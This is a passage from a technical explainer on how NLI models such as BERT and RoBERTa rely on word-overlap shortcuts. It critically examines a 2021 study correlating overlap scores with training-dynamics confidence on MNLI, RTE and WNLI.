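# Reliance of natural language inference models on word-overlap shortcuts, in and out of distribution

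## Natural language inference, the overlap shortcut and unfamiliar test data

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the *hypothesis*, follows from another, the *premise*. Researchers use it to test language understanding because solving it properly requires little beyond working out what the two sentences mean. But a model can also score well by counting shared words if most hypotheses that repeat the premise's words follow from it. Adila and Kang (2021), in *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, proposed that models use this shortcut more when the test sentences differ from the sentences they trained on.

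### Labels, fine-tuning and predicted probabilities

Most NLI datasets have three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The examples here come from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), which introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI).

- Entailment: the premise makes the hypothesis true. "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" entails "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11."
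- Contradiction: the premise makes the hypothesis false. "Met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."
- Neutral: the premise settles nothing either way. "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is neutral towards "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy."

These labels are majority votes among five people, who do not always agree. One of the four annotators who rechecked the lacto-vegetarian pair chose entailment. Some datasets merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment.

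Most of these models derive from BERT, a network trained in two stages (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). In pre-training, the network reads about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia and learns to predict a randomly selected 15 percent of the word pieces from their context. Fine-tuning then continues training the same parameters on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, the network takes the premise and hypothesis together as one sequence. The large pretrained part, the *encoder*, turns that sequence into a vector, which has 768 entries in the smaller BERT. A small new layer, the *classifier head*, turns the vector into one score per label. With three labels, the head has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, while the encoder has some 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters in both. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a common variant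 with an extra layer between the encoder and the output layer. The extra layer starts from its pretrained values, and only the output layer starts from scratch.

A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of label k is

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)].

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction thus give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training raises the probability of the true label by reducing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. An *epoch* is one full pass through the training set. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs in batches of 32 examples, which on MNLI is about 12,300 parameter updates per epoch. A researcher can record the probability of the true label for any example after each epoch and see how it changes during training.

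### The overlap score

The overlap score is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

overlap = |premise words ∩ hypothesis words| / |hypothesis words|.

For the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge," the label is non-entailment, because in the premise the judge does the paying. But all five words of the hypothesis (the, actor, paid, the, judge) occur in the premise, so the score is 5/5 = 1. If the premise is instead "The judge was paid by the actor," the label becomes entailment, but the score is still 1 because it doesn't depend on word order.

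In the MNLI examples above, the Boston hypothesis scores 10/11, or 0.91, since only "got" is missing from the premise. The girlfriend hypothesis scores 3/8 and the cheese hypothesis 1/10. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, use the same formula (their worked examples also count a repeated word each time it appears) and give an entailment pair with an overlap of 0, in which "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside." High overlap therefore neither guarantees entailment nor is necessary for it.

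### Why the training data reward counting words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, named the *lexical overlap heuristic*, the assumption that a premise entails every hypothesis built from its own words. They searched the MNLI training set for pairs in which the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, and found 2,158 labelled entailment and 261 labelled something else. Entailment is therefore the label for about nine in ten of these pairs, compared with about one in three across MNLI, where the labels are roughly balanced.

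Even the 261 contradicting pairs may teach a model less than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care." A model can label these correctly by learning a separate rule about negation, without giving up the overlap heuristic. The other 128 are pairs such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency," which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency." McCoy and colleagues suspect that such examples are too rare in a training set of 392,702 to discourage the heuristic. The loss function also helps preserve it. A pair that the model already labels correctly with probability 0.99 contributes a loss of only 0.01, so training does little to change how the model reaches that answer.

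But complete overlap is rare. The 2,419 pairs make up about 0.6 percent of the training set, and if the association existed only there, it would hardly matter for ordinary examples. A weaker association appears in the rest of the data. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, measured average overlap in a sample of 2,750 MNLI training pairs and got 25.2 percent for entailment, 17.3 for contradiction and 15.4 for neutral. (These figures are low because their measure, unlike the overlap score, divides the shared words by all the different words in both sentences.) Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on MNLI pairs in which they had masked every word that the two sentences did not share. It reached 56.3 percent accuracy on the development set,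 compared with about 33 percent for guessing and 86.4 percent for the same kind of model with the full text. This overstates how well the overlap score alone can predict the label, since the model could also see which words the sentences shared and where they stood, but it shows that the shared words carry a good deal of information about the label.

Asael and colleagues think a proper NLI model should do no better than chance from the shared words alone. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, take a different view, based on two quantities from causal analysis. The *probability of necessity* of a feature is the chance that the label would change if the feature were altered. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails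 "The actor paid the doctor." Replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with "teacher," or "doctor" with "guard," removes the entailment, and only a near-synonym would preserve it. Overlap thus has a high probability of necessity for entailment, but its probability of sufficiency is limited.

This position is more convincing, provided that "necessity" is read as an average over examples, since "People are outside" shows an entailment with no overlap. On this view, a model that never responded to overlap would fail to use real evidence, and the mistake is to treat overlap as sufficient.

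### Four datasets

**MNLI** has 392,702 training pairs, with premises from sources such as fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. The training set covers only five of the corpus's ten genres. The *matched* test set comes from those five, and the *mismatched* test set comes from the other five.

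**RTE** (Recognizing Textual Entailment) combines data from a series of annual competitions, with text from news and Wikipedia. It has only about 2,500 training pairs. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included it in *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks, and reduced its labels to two, entailment and non-entailment.

**WNLI** (Winograd NLI), from the same collection, has only 634 training pairs. In each pair, the premise contains an ambiguous pronoun, and the hypothesis is a version of the premise with the pronoun replaced by one of its possible referents. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. In an invented example, "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too big" entails "The cup was too big" but not "The box was too big." Both hypotheses have an overlap score of 1.

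McCoy and colleagues built the test set **HANS** (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to expose the heuristic. It has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates, and half of the pairs are entailments. A third of the pairs target lexical overlap in general. Another third target the *subsequence heuristic*, the assumption that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced"). The rest target the *constituent heuristic*, the assumption that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept"). Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so a model that uses only overlap cannot score above 50 percent. The models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI labeled nearly every pair "entailment".

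### Two kinds of unfamiliar data

Test examples are *in-distribution* when they come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they come from a different one. For a model trained on MNLI, the matched sets are in-distribution, while RTE, WNLI and HANS are OOD. These three are OOD in different ways, which is important for claims about shortcuts.

Some OOD data is text from another natural source. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) calls this change *background shift*, in which features such as genre and style change while the features that bear on the label stay much the same. Unfamiliar text is not always harder. The paper reports that the accuracy of a model trained on MNLI fell from 84.8 percent on MNLI to 76.5 percent on RTE, but that of a model trained on RTE rose from 75.1 percent on RTE to 77.3 percent on MNLI.

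The overlap shortcut may work well on such data. Vania and colleagues built new datasets from news and Wikipedia, some by having people write hypotheses and others by pairing existing sentences automatically. Entailment pairs had the highest average overlap in every training set. In the automatically paired news sentences, average overlap was 46.6 percent for entailment, 21.8 percent for contradiction and 23.0 percent for neutral, a much wider gap than in MNLI. A model that learned to rely on word overlap from MNLI would often be right on these sentences.

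The other kind is a *diagnostic set* such as HANS, whose builders choose examples so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer on a known share of them. A model that always answers "entailment" when overlap is complete is wrong on 11 percent of the MNLI training pairs with complete overlap and on 50 percent of the HANS pairs. The model follows the same rule on both sets, and only the share of examples that contradict the rule differs. A fall in accuracy from MNLI to HANS can therefore show that a shortcut fails more often on unfamiliar data without showing that the model uses it more there.

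HANS changes the sentence constructions as well as the labels. Joshi and colleagues point out that its non-entailment examples depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs of probability ("Probably the artists saw the authors"). Some failures that look like reliance on overlap may instead occur because the model never learned these constructions.

WNLI has features of both groups. It differs from MNLI in genre, but like a diagnostic set, it also makes the overlap shortcut much less useful. Its sentences come from a reading test and were written by hand to defeat simple statistical methods. Each hypothesis replaces a pronoun with a referent already in the sentence, so overlap stays high whether or not the hypothesis follows.

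### The question

Adila and Kang hypothesize that models rely even more on shortcut characteristics when labeling OOD examples, because those examples share fewer generalizable characteristics with the training set. To recognize that "got" can mean "received," or that a passive reverses who did what, a model must have learned about those particular words and constructions. But it can count shared words in any pair of sentences, whatever the genre. If unfamiliar text contains less of what the model has learned to recognize, word overlap may be most of the evidence it has left.

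This may not happen, though. A model could be equally sensitive to overlap everywhere, or it could be less sensitive on unfamiliar text and just become less certain of its answers. To distinguish between these possibilities, we have to measure how much the model's predictions depend on overlap, separately for familiar and unfamiliar examples. Accuracy alone does not measure this dependence.

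## The 2021 study that tracked overlap and confidence over epochs

After each training epoch, Adila and Kang measured this dependence by correlating the overlap scores of a set of examples with the probabilities that the model had given to the true labels up to that point. They did this separately for training, in-distribution test and OOD test examples. Their eight-page paper appeared at a NeurIPS 2021 workshop, and they call their evidence preliminary.

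### Confidence and variability

Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives to an example's true label at the end of the first epoch, p₂ the same probability at the end of the second, and so on. After E epochs, the example's *confidence* μ and *variability* σ are

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E ).

An example's confidence is the average probability the model gives its true label across epochs, and its variability is the standard deviation of that probability. If the probabilities over four epochs are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the example has a confidence of 0.65 and a variability of 0.29.

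Confidence here refers to the probability the model gives to the true label, not, as in ordinary speech, to whatever answer it picks. If a model gives 0.98 to a wrong label in every epoch, the example's confidence is at most 0.02.

Confidence also lags behind the model's current predictions. In the example above, the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 after the fourth epoch, but confidence is still 0.65 because the early epochs pull the average down. By the eighth epoch, each new probability makes up only an eighth of the average, so a late change in the model barely moves the curve.

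### Data maps

A *data map* is a scatter plot of examples, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced it and named three regions:

- Easy to learn: high confidence and low variability. The model gives the correct label early and keeps giving it.
- Hard to learn: low confidence and low variability. The model gives the wrong label in nearly every epoch.
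- Ambiguous: high variability. The probability of the true label changes a lot during training.

The points form a curved band because an average close to 0 or 1 leaves little room for variation. An example with confidence μ has a variability of at most √(μ(1 − μ)), which is about 0.22 when μ is 0.95.

The name "ambiguous" can mislead, because the region includes examples that the model learned late as well as ones on which its predictions keep changing. Suppose the model gives an example's true label a probability of 0.1 in the first two epochs and 0.9 in the next six. The example then has a confidence of 0.70 and a variability of 0.35, which puts it in the ambiguous region, although the model has labelled it correctly six times in a row.

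Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped the training examples of four datasets, including MNLI, and found that most were easy to learn. Many of the hard ones had wrong labels. To test this, they flipped 1 percent of the labels in WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles similar to those behind WNLI, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. They then trained a simple classifier to find wrong labels from confidence alone and ran it on the original data. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample by hand and judged 67 percent of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13 percent of the others.

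An example's position on the map shows how the model did on it but not why. Attempts to use the map's regions to reduce reliance on shortcuts have had mixed results. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous third of MNLI, and it scored 66.9 percent on a hand-written out-of-distribution test, compared with 65.0 percent for a model trained on all of MNLI. *Generalization in NLI* (2021), which studied the overlap heuristic, found no improvement from training only on ambiguous and hard examples.

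Adila and Kang also drew maps for test examples, where the regions mean something different. If a training example stays in the low-confidence, hard-to-learn region even though the model is trained on its label every epoch, that is a reason to suspect the label is wrong. The model isn't trained on test examples, so "hard to learn" on a test map is better read as "consistently misclassified," for whatever reason. When Swayamdipta and colleagues wanted to map the development examples of another NLI dataset, they first added those examples to the training data.

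### The three correlations and their expected signs

After each epoch, Adila and Kang calculated the correlation between overlap score and confidence separately for the training, in-distribution test and OOD test examples. They plotted the three resulting curves over the epochs, both for all classes together and for each class. They take a high absolute correlation within a class as a sign that the model has adopted the heuristic. If models rely more on overlap when the data is unfamiliar, the OOD curve should therefore be further from zero than the other two.

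The expected sign of the correlation depends on the class because confidence is the probability the model assigns to the true label. For entailed pairs, a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment assigns more probability to the true label as overlap rises, so the correlation is positive. For non-entailed pairs, the same behaviour lowers the probability of the true label, so the correlation is negative.

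A toy case shows the effect of combining the two classes. It has five entailed pairs and five non-entailed pairs with the same overlap scores, and a two-label model that gives pairs with equal overlap the same probability of entailment.

| Overlap score | Confidence, entailed pair | Confidence, non-entailed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
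| 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

For the entailed pairs, the mean overlap is 0.8 and the mean confidence is 0.45. Multiplying each pair's deviation from one mean by its deviation from the other and adding up the products gives 0.08. The squared deviations add up to 0.10 for overlap and 0.075 for confidence. The Pearson correlation is therefore

r = 0.08 / √(0.10 × 0.075) ≈ 0.92.

The correlation is −0.92 for the non-entailed pairs and exactly 0 for all ten pairs together. A model can therefore have a pooled correlation near zero whether its output depends strongly on overlap or not at all.

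The cancellation is exact only if the classes have the same size and the same overlap scores. WNLI comes close. Wang and colleagues report that its training set is balanced between the two labels, and overlap is high under both. MNLI is further off because two thirds of its pairs are non-entailed and its entailed pairs have higher overlap on average.

### Training runs and test sets

Adila and Kang fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pre-training on more text. They used batches of 20 examples, a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the same random seed throughout. They combined three datasets into three pairings:

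| Training set | In-distribution test | OOD test | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI development set (matched) | WNLI training set | 8 |
| MNLI | MNLI development set (matched) | RTE development set | 8 |
| RTE | RTE development set | WNLI training set | 50 |

The researchers chose the number of epochs based on when the training error levelled off, at around 0.02. With batches of 20, one epoch is about 19,600 parameter updates on MNLI but about 125 on RTE, so all 50 epochs on RTE involve fewer updates than a third of an epoch on MNLI. The first measurement on MNLI comes after a full epoch, so the curves don't show how anything the model learns about overlap develops during those 19,600 updates.

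Neither model trained on WNLI, so its training set can legitimately be used for testing. It is also larger than the validation set, which has only 70 examples according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Still, only about half of the 634 training pairs are entailed, so the curve for entailed WNLI pairs is based on about 317 examples.

In a typical pair from that survey, the premise is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," and the hypothesis is "The demonstrators feared violence." The overlap score is 1. It is also 1 for "The city councilmen feared violence," which is how most people read the premise.

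The study used one seed, so it has only one run for each training set. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) recommends using many seeds to study how models change during training. Two other studies give some evidence that the measures themselves are stable. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared five seeds on WinoGrande and found average correlations of at least 0.75 between runs, for both confidence and variability. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, replaced RoBERTa with three other encoders on a sentiment dataset and found that examples mostly kept their relative positions on the map. But both results concern examples that the models trained on. A model's answers to unfamiliar examples, which training never corrects, could well vary more between runs.

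### What happened on the maps

In the main text, Adila and Kang discuss only the pairing of MNLI with WNLI. They expected most OOD examples to stay in the hard region throughout training and most in-distribution test examples to end up in the easy region. To examine the role of overlap, they coloured each example by whether it supported the heuristic (high overlap and entailed), contradicted it (high overlap and not entailed) or did neither, and compared the maps after epochs 2 and 8.

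On the training map, contradicting examples either stayed in the hard region or moved towards the ambiguous one, as one would expect of a model that has learned to associate shared words with entailment. On the test map, the WNLI pairs that stayed in the hard region were supporting examples. Adila and Kang conjecture that the kinds of example that are easy and hard for the model "completely flip" on OOD data.

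A simpler explanation is that the model tends to answer "non-entailment" on WNLI. Models of the time were bad at working out what a pronoun refers to. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reported that no system on the public leaderboard for GLUE, the collection that includes WNLI, had done better than always guessing WNLI's most frequent label. A model that can't resolve the pronoun will give similar probabilities of entailment to "The demonstrators feared violence" and "The city councilmen feared violence." If those probabilities are low, the entailed pairs fall in the hard region and the non-entailed pairs in the easy region. Since overlap is high almost everywhere in WNLI, nearly all the entailed pairs are supporting examples. The apparent flip could then come from a general tendency towards one label, with no change in how the model treats overlap.

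Adila and Kang also noticed that supporting and contradicting examples mixed in the easy region of the training map by epoch 8, while the WNLI examples mixed much less in the ambiguous region of the test map. They suggest that the model acquires more generalizable knowledge during training but is slower to apply it to OOD examples. The mixing on the training map is weak evidence for this. By epoch 8 the training error is about 0.02, so the model assigns high probability to the true labels of nearly all training examples, as it would even if it had simply memorized the exceptions.

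### What happened to the correlations

When all examples were pooled, the correlations were low for the training set, the in-distribution test set and WNLI. Among entailed pairs, the WNLI curve separated from the other two and kept rising over the epochs, with what Adila and Kang call "a huge difference in value." They only plot the curves and give no coefficients in the text. They conclude that the rising curve confirms their hypothesis, a much stronger claim than the "preliminary evidence" of their abstract.

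For the training and in-distribution sets, the pooled curve follows the curve for entailed pairs, but for WNLI it slopes downwards while the entailed curve rises. Adila and Kang think this might mean that the knowledge the model uses is consistent across classes on familiar data but conflicts on OOD data.

The pooled and entailed results need not conflict. In the toy case, a single rule, that more overlap means a higher probability of entailment, produces opposite correlations in the two classes. WNLI's classes are about equal in size and similar in overlap, so if the pooled correlation falls while the entailed one rises, the correlation among non-entailed pairs is probably falling. Reliance on overlap would produce this pattern, so finding it would support the hypothesis better than the entailed curve alone. If confidence instead rose with overlap in both classes, it would be more likely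 that high-overlap pairs are easier for some other reason.

The appendix has plots that could settle this, with curves for non-entailed pairs in all three pairings. Adila and Kang don't discuss these curves or use them in their argument. Nor do they discuss or use the pooled and entailed curves for the other two pairings, so the finding they argue from comes from only one of the three. This is unfortunate, because a rising curve from MNLI to RTE, whose sentences are ordinary news and encyclopedia text, would show that the effect doesn't depend on WNLI's peculiar construction, and one from RTE to WNLI would show that it doesn't depend on training with MNLI. Their only comment on RTE is that its maps are hard to use because it contains few examples related to the heuristic.

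The appendix also introduces another overlap measure, which divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the premise instead of the hypothesis. For the councilmen pair above, this gives 4/11, or 0.36, while the overlap score is 1. With "The city councilmen feared violence" as the hypothesis, it rises to 5/11, or 0.45, while the overlap score remains 1. The measure therefore depends heavily on the hypothesis's length relative to the premise. It also fits the overlap heuristic less well, because the heuristic concerns whether the *hypothesis* contains words that are not in the premise. Adila and Kang plot the measure for all three pairings without comment, and the captions still use the original score's name.

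### A rising slope and a high level

The rising WNLI curve is hard to reconcile with the map, where the supporting WNLI pairs stayed in the hard region. The model kept predicting non-entailment for these pairs despite their high overlap. If it had been predicting entailment because the sentences share their words, these pairs should have been the easiest, since the heuristic gives the right answer on them.

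The toy case shows how both observations can be true. Among its entailed pairs, the correlation is 0.92 but the mean confidence is 0.45. If the confidences were the probabilities from a single epoch, the two-label model would predict non-entailment for three of the five pairs, including the one with 0.9 overlap. Confidence rises steeply, by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in overlap, but it starts low.

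A second model might have confidences of 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.95 on the same five pairs. Its mean confidence is 0.95, and it predicts entailment every time. The correlation between its confidence and overlap is only about 0.14, because its confidence hardly varies and the small variation has little to do with overlap. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS behaved much like this one, labeling nearly every high-overlap pair an entailment. They are the standard example of reliance on the overlap heuristic. By Adila and Kang's measure, such a model would seem to rely on overlap less than the model that rejects most of the entailments.

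"Relying on overlap" can mean that the model's probability of entailment rises with overlap (slope) or that the model predicts entailment when overlap is high (level). McCoy and colleagues defined the heuristic in the second sense. The within-class correlation is at best imperfect evidence about slope, because it measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

On WNLI, Adila and Kang's results suggest a positive slope and a low level among the entailed pairs, which is compatible with a model that becomes more sensitive to overlap on unfamiliar text. But the overlap heuristic cannot explain why the model gets these pairs wrong, because following it would have given the correct answers. Something else must be biasing the model towards non-entailment, and the correlation does not show what it is.

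### Details the paper leaves out

Adila and Kang label their correlations ρ but do not specify the type. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the values, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. The choice hardly matters in the toy case, since Spearman's correlation is 0.90. It could matter more on WNLI, where many pairs have an overlap score of 1 and so tie in rank.

A more serious omission is how the study matched MNLI's three labels to the two labels of WNLI and RTE. The confidence for non-entailment could be the sum of the neutral and contradiction probabilities, or the larger of the two. With probabilities of 0.67 for entailment, 0.24 for neutral and 0.09 for contradiction, a non-entailed pair has a confidence of 0.33 by the first method and 0.24 by the second. An entailed pair has a confidence of 0.67 either way, so the choice affects the non-entailed and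 pooled curves but not the entailed curve. Merging the labels before training would change the model itself, and therefore all the curves.

A mismatch in label numbering could also produce the flip. Datasets store labels as numbers, and the same number can stand for different labels in different datasets. If the numbers for MNLI and WNLI were not matched correctly, the "confidence" for an entailed WNLI pair would be the probability of some other label, and a model that called most of these pairs entailments would seem to be getting them wrong. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but because the result reverses completely between the two datasets, it would help to see the conversion spelled out.

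The paper also does not specify the size of RoBERTa or how high the overlap score must be for a pair to count as supporting or contradicting. If the requirement is complete overlap, the training map shows only about 0.6 percent of MNLI's training pairs.

Adila and Kang acknowledge two limitations. Their OOD sets may not be cleanly separate from the training data, and some unobserved variable may explain the correlation between overlap and confidence. To address the second, they propose repeating the measurements on random subsets of the data, which they liken to a randomized controlled experiment. This would show whether the correlation depends on a few examples, but it would not remove a hidden cause. For example, if shorter hypotheses have higher overlap and are also easier to label, the same will be true in every random subset. In a randomized experiment, the researcher assigns the suspected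 cause at random, which here would mean changing a pair's overlap while keeping its meaning and label fixed.

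## Why a higher correlation need not mean heavier reliance

Two groups of examples can show very different correlations between overlap and confidence even if the model treats overlap the same way in both. The correlation also depends on how much overlap varies within the group, how sure the model already is, what else changes with overlap, and how many examples there are. Adila and Kang compared groups that differ in all of these respects.

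### The spread of overlap scores

Take a group of entailed pairs, and suppose that the model's confidence follows a straight line in overlap, plus a remainder that has nothing to do with overlap:

confidence = α + β × overlap + remainder.

Here β is how much confidence would rise if overlap went from 0 to 1. Let σx be the standard deviation of overlap in the group and σe that of the remainder. The covariance of overlap and confidence is then βσx², and the standard deviation of confidence is √(β²σx² + σe²). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation:

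r = βσx / √(β²σx² + σe²).

Suppose two groups of examples have the same slope (β = 1) and the same residual standard deviation (σe = 0.2), but the standard deviation of their overlap scores, σx, differs. If σx is 0.2 in the first group, the correlation between overlap and confidence is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.71. If σx is 0.05 in the second, the correlation is 0.05/√(0.0025 + 0.04), or 0.24. In both groups, an extra 0.1 of overlap raises confidence by 0.1.

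Statisticians call this effect range restriction. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic adults in which abdominal circumference and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85 overall, but different correlations within categories of body mass index. Splitting the patients this way narrows the range of body mass index in each group, so the correlations would change even if the relationship between the two measures were the same for everyone.

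One remedy is to compare slopes, since β is 1 in both of the groups above. Baguley similarly argues that psychologists are generally better off with simple, unstandardized measures of effect than with r. Adila and Kang report neither slopes nor the spread of overlap in each dataset.

### Overlap scores in WNLI

Overlap hardly varies in WNLI because Wang and colleagues made each hypothesis by replacing a pronoun in the premise with one of its possible referents, which adds few or no new words.

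Of the first 100 WNLI training pairs shown on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, 91 have an overlap score of 1 if capitals, punctuation and possessive endings are ignored. These include 45 of the 50 entailed pairs and 46 of the 50 non-entailed pairs. About half of the WNLI pairs with complete overlap are therefore entailments, compared with about nine in ten in MNLI's training set, so the overlap score gives almost no information about the label in WNLI.

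Among the 50 entailed pairs, the standard deviation of overlap is about 0.06. With β at 1 and σe at 0.2, that gives a correlation of 0.29. MNLI's overlap scores vary much more (the three MNLI examples near the start of this reference range from 0.1 to 0.91), so the same model should show a higher correlation there. Range restriction alone would put the WNLI curve below the MNLI curves, but Adila and Kang found it above them for entailed pairs. This somewhat supports their interpretation, because some other factor is outweighing the effect of the narrow range, and it could be a larger cue weight.

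The few entailed pairs with incomplete overlap could also explain the higher correlation, since the correlation comes entirely from comparing them with the rest. The first 100 rows contain five such pairs. In two of them, the only new word in the hypothesis is "the." For example, one premise mentions "that axe," and the hypothesis is "The axe is too small." The other three add content. One premise describes humans who lived 20,000 years ago and hunted for deer, and the hypothesis calls them "prehistoric." Another hypothesis refers to "the old house," while the premise mentions only a house that Joe has sold.

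The pair with the lowest overlap score has the premise "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although she was open" and the hypothesis "She saw that Janie was open." The words "saw" and "that" are not in the premise, so the score is 4/6. The dataset labels the pair an entailment, but the premise doesn't establish that Emma saw anything. A model that interpreted both sentences correctly might well give entailment a low probability here, which would raise the correlation between overlap and confidence.

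The Janie pair accounts for just over half of the variance in overlap among the 50 pairs. Suppose that the model's confidence on the other 49 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 and is unrelated to overlap. If its confidence on the Janie pair is 0.1, the correlation for all 50 is 0.20 instead of 0. A single pair would matter less among all the entailed pairs in WNLI, but there are probably more like it. A scatter plot would show how much such pairs contribute to the correlation.

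### Saturation

The straight line above can't hold everywhere, because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. The model's evidence adds up on another scale, the *log-odds*, which has no limits:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)].

In a two-label model, the log-odds of entailment are the score for entailment minus the score for non-entailment. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, of 2 to 0.88, and of 4 to 0.98. The cue weight is how far the log-odds move when only the cue changes.

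Suppose that raising overlap from 0.5 to 1.0 adds 2 to the log-odds of entailment for every pair, familiar or not. A familiar pair that the model recognizes as an entailment might start at a probability of 0.90. Its log-odds would rise from 2.2 to 4.2, and its probability to 0.985. An unfamiliar pair that the model is less sure about might start at 0.14. Its log-odds would rise from −1.8 to 0.2, and its probability to 0.55. The cue weight is the same, but the probability rises by 0.085 for the familiar pair and 0.41 for the unfamiliar one.

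When a model's log-odds change slightly, its predicted probability p changes by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so when the model is nearly certain, a small change in log-odds barely moves the probability, whatever caused it.

If each of the two movements is a straight line, a rise of 0.085 over half a unit of overlap gives a slope β of 0.17 for the familiar pairs, and a rise of 0.41 gives 0.82 for the unfamiliar ones. With σx and σe both at 0.2, the correlation is 0.17 for the familiar pairs and 0.63 for the unfamiliar ones. Even if σx for the unfamiliar pairs is only 0.06, as in WNLI, their correlation is 0.24, still above the familiar pairs' 0.17.

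Both groups can have the same σe even though saturation also compresses the differences in confidence that have other causes. Familiar data usually includes some pairs that the model gets badly wrong, often because the label is wrong, and a few such pairs keep σe high. For example, if confidence is 0.98 on 96 percent of the pairs and 0 on the other 4 percent, its standard deviation is 0.19. The correlation then falls as β shrinks, whereas it would stay roughly the same if σe shrank in the same proportion.

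Saturation may explain less of the WNLI result than these numbers suggest, because the same compression happens near 0. Raising a pair's log-odds by 2 moves it only from 0.015 to 0.10. On Adila and Kang's maps, the supporting WNLI pairs stayed in the hard region, where confidence is low in every epoch. If most of them were close to 0, their slope would be shallow too. The maps show broad regions, so it is hard to tell how many pairs were far enough from 0 for their confidence to change much.

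Researchers can avoid part of this problem by leaving probabilities out of the calculation. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) builds its data maps from the model's pre-softmax score for the true label, which does not saturate. The log-odds are safer still, because adding 5 to every label's score raises the true label's score by 5 but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the log-odds, unchanged.

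### Averaging over epochs

The WNLI curve for entailed pairs was high and kept rising, but the rise does not necessarily mean that the model was relying more on overlap. Confidence is an average over all epochs so far, so the curve can rise long after the model has stopped changing.

Suppose that a model gives entailed pairs with complete overlap and entailed pairs with half overlap the same probability in the first epoch, and that from the second epoch on, it gives the complete-overlap pairs 0.4 more. The gap in *confidence* is then 0.20 after two epochs, 0.30 after four and 0.35 after eight. The gap keeps growing even though the model changed only once, because *confidence* is an average over all epochs so far.

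Averaging can raise the correlation even if the model's response to overlap never changes at all. Predictions on a given pair fluctuate from epoch to epoch, and an average smooths out these fluctuations but keeps any steady effect of overlap. With β at 1, σx at 0.05 and a remainder that varies independently in each epoch with a standard deviation of 0.2, σe after E epochs is 0.2/√E:

| Epochs averaged | σe | Correlation |
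|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

This is an extreme case, since much of what makes a pair easy or hard for the model persists from one epoch to the next. If half of the remainder's variance is permanent, the correlation after eight epochs is only 0.32. But the effect is probably stronger on OOD data, because training repeatedly pushes the model's answers on familiar examples in the same direction but does not keep its answers on WNLI stable. Averaging also magnifies both positive and negative correlations, so it could contribute to the decline of the pooled WNLI curve as well as the rise of the entailed one.

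Adila and Kang could easily have fixed this by correlating overlap with each epoch's probabilities separately, since they had to record those probabilities to average them.

### Hypothesis length and other hidden causes

All of these calculations assume that the remainder is unrelated to overlap. If something else affects confidence and also varies with overlap, confidence can correlate with overlap even in a model whose cue weight is zero.

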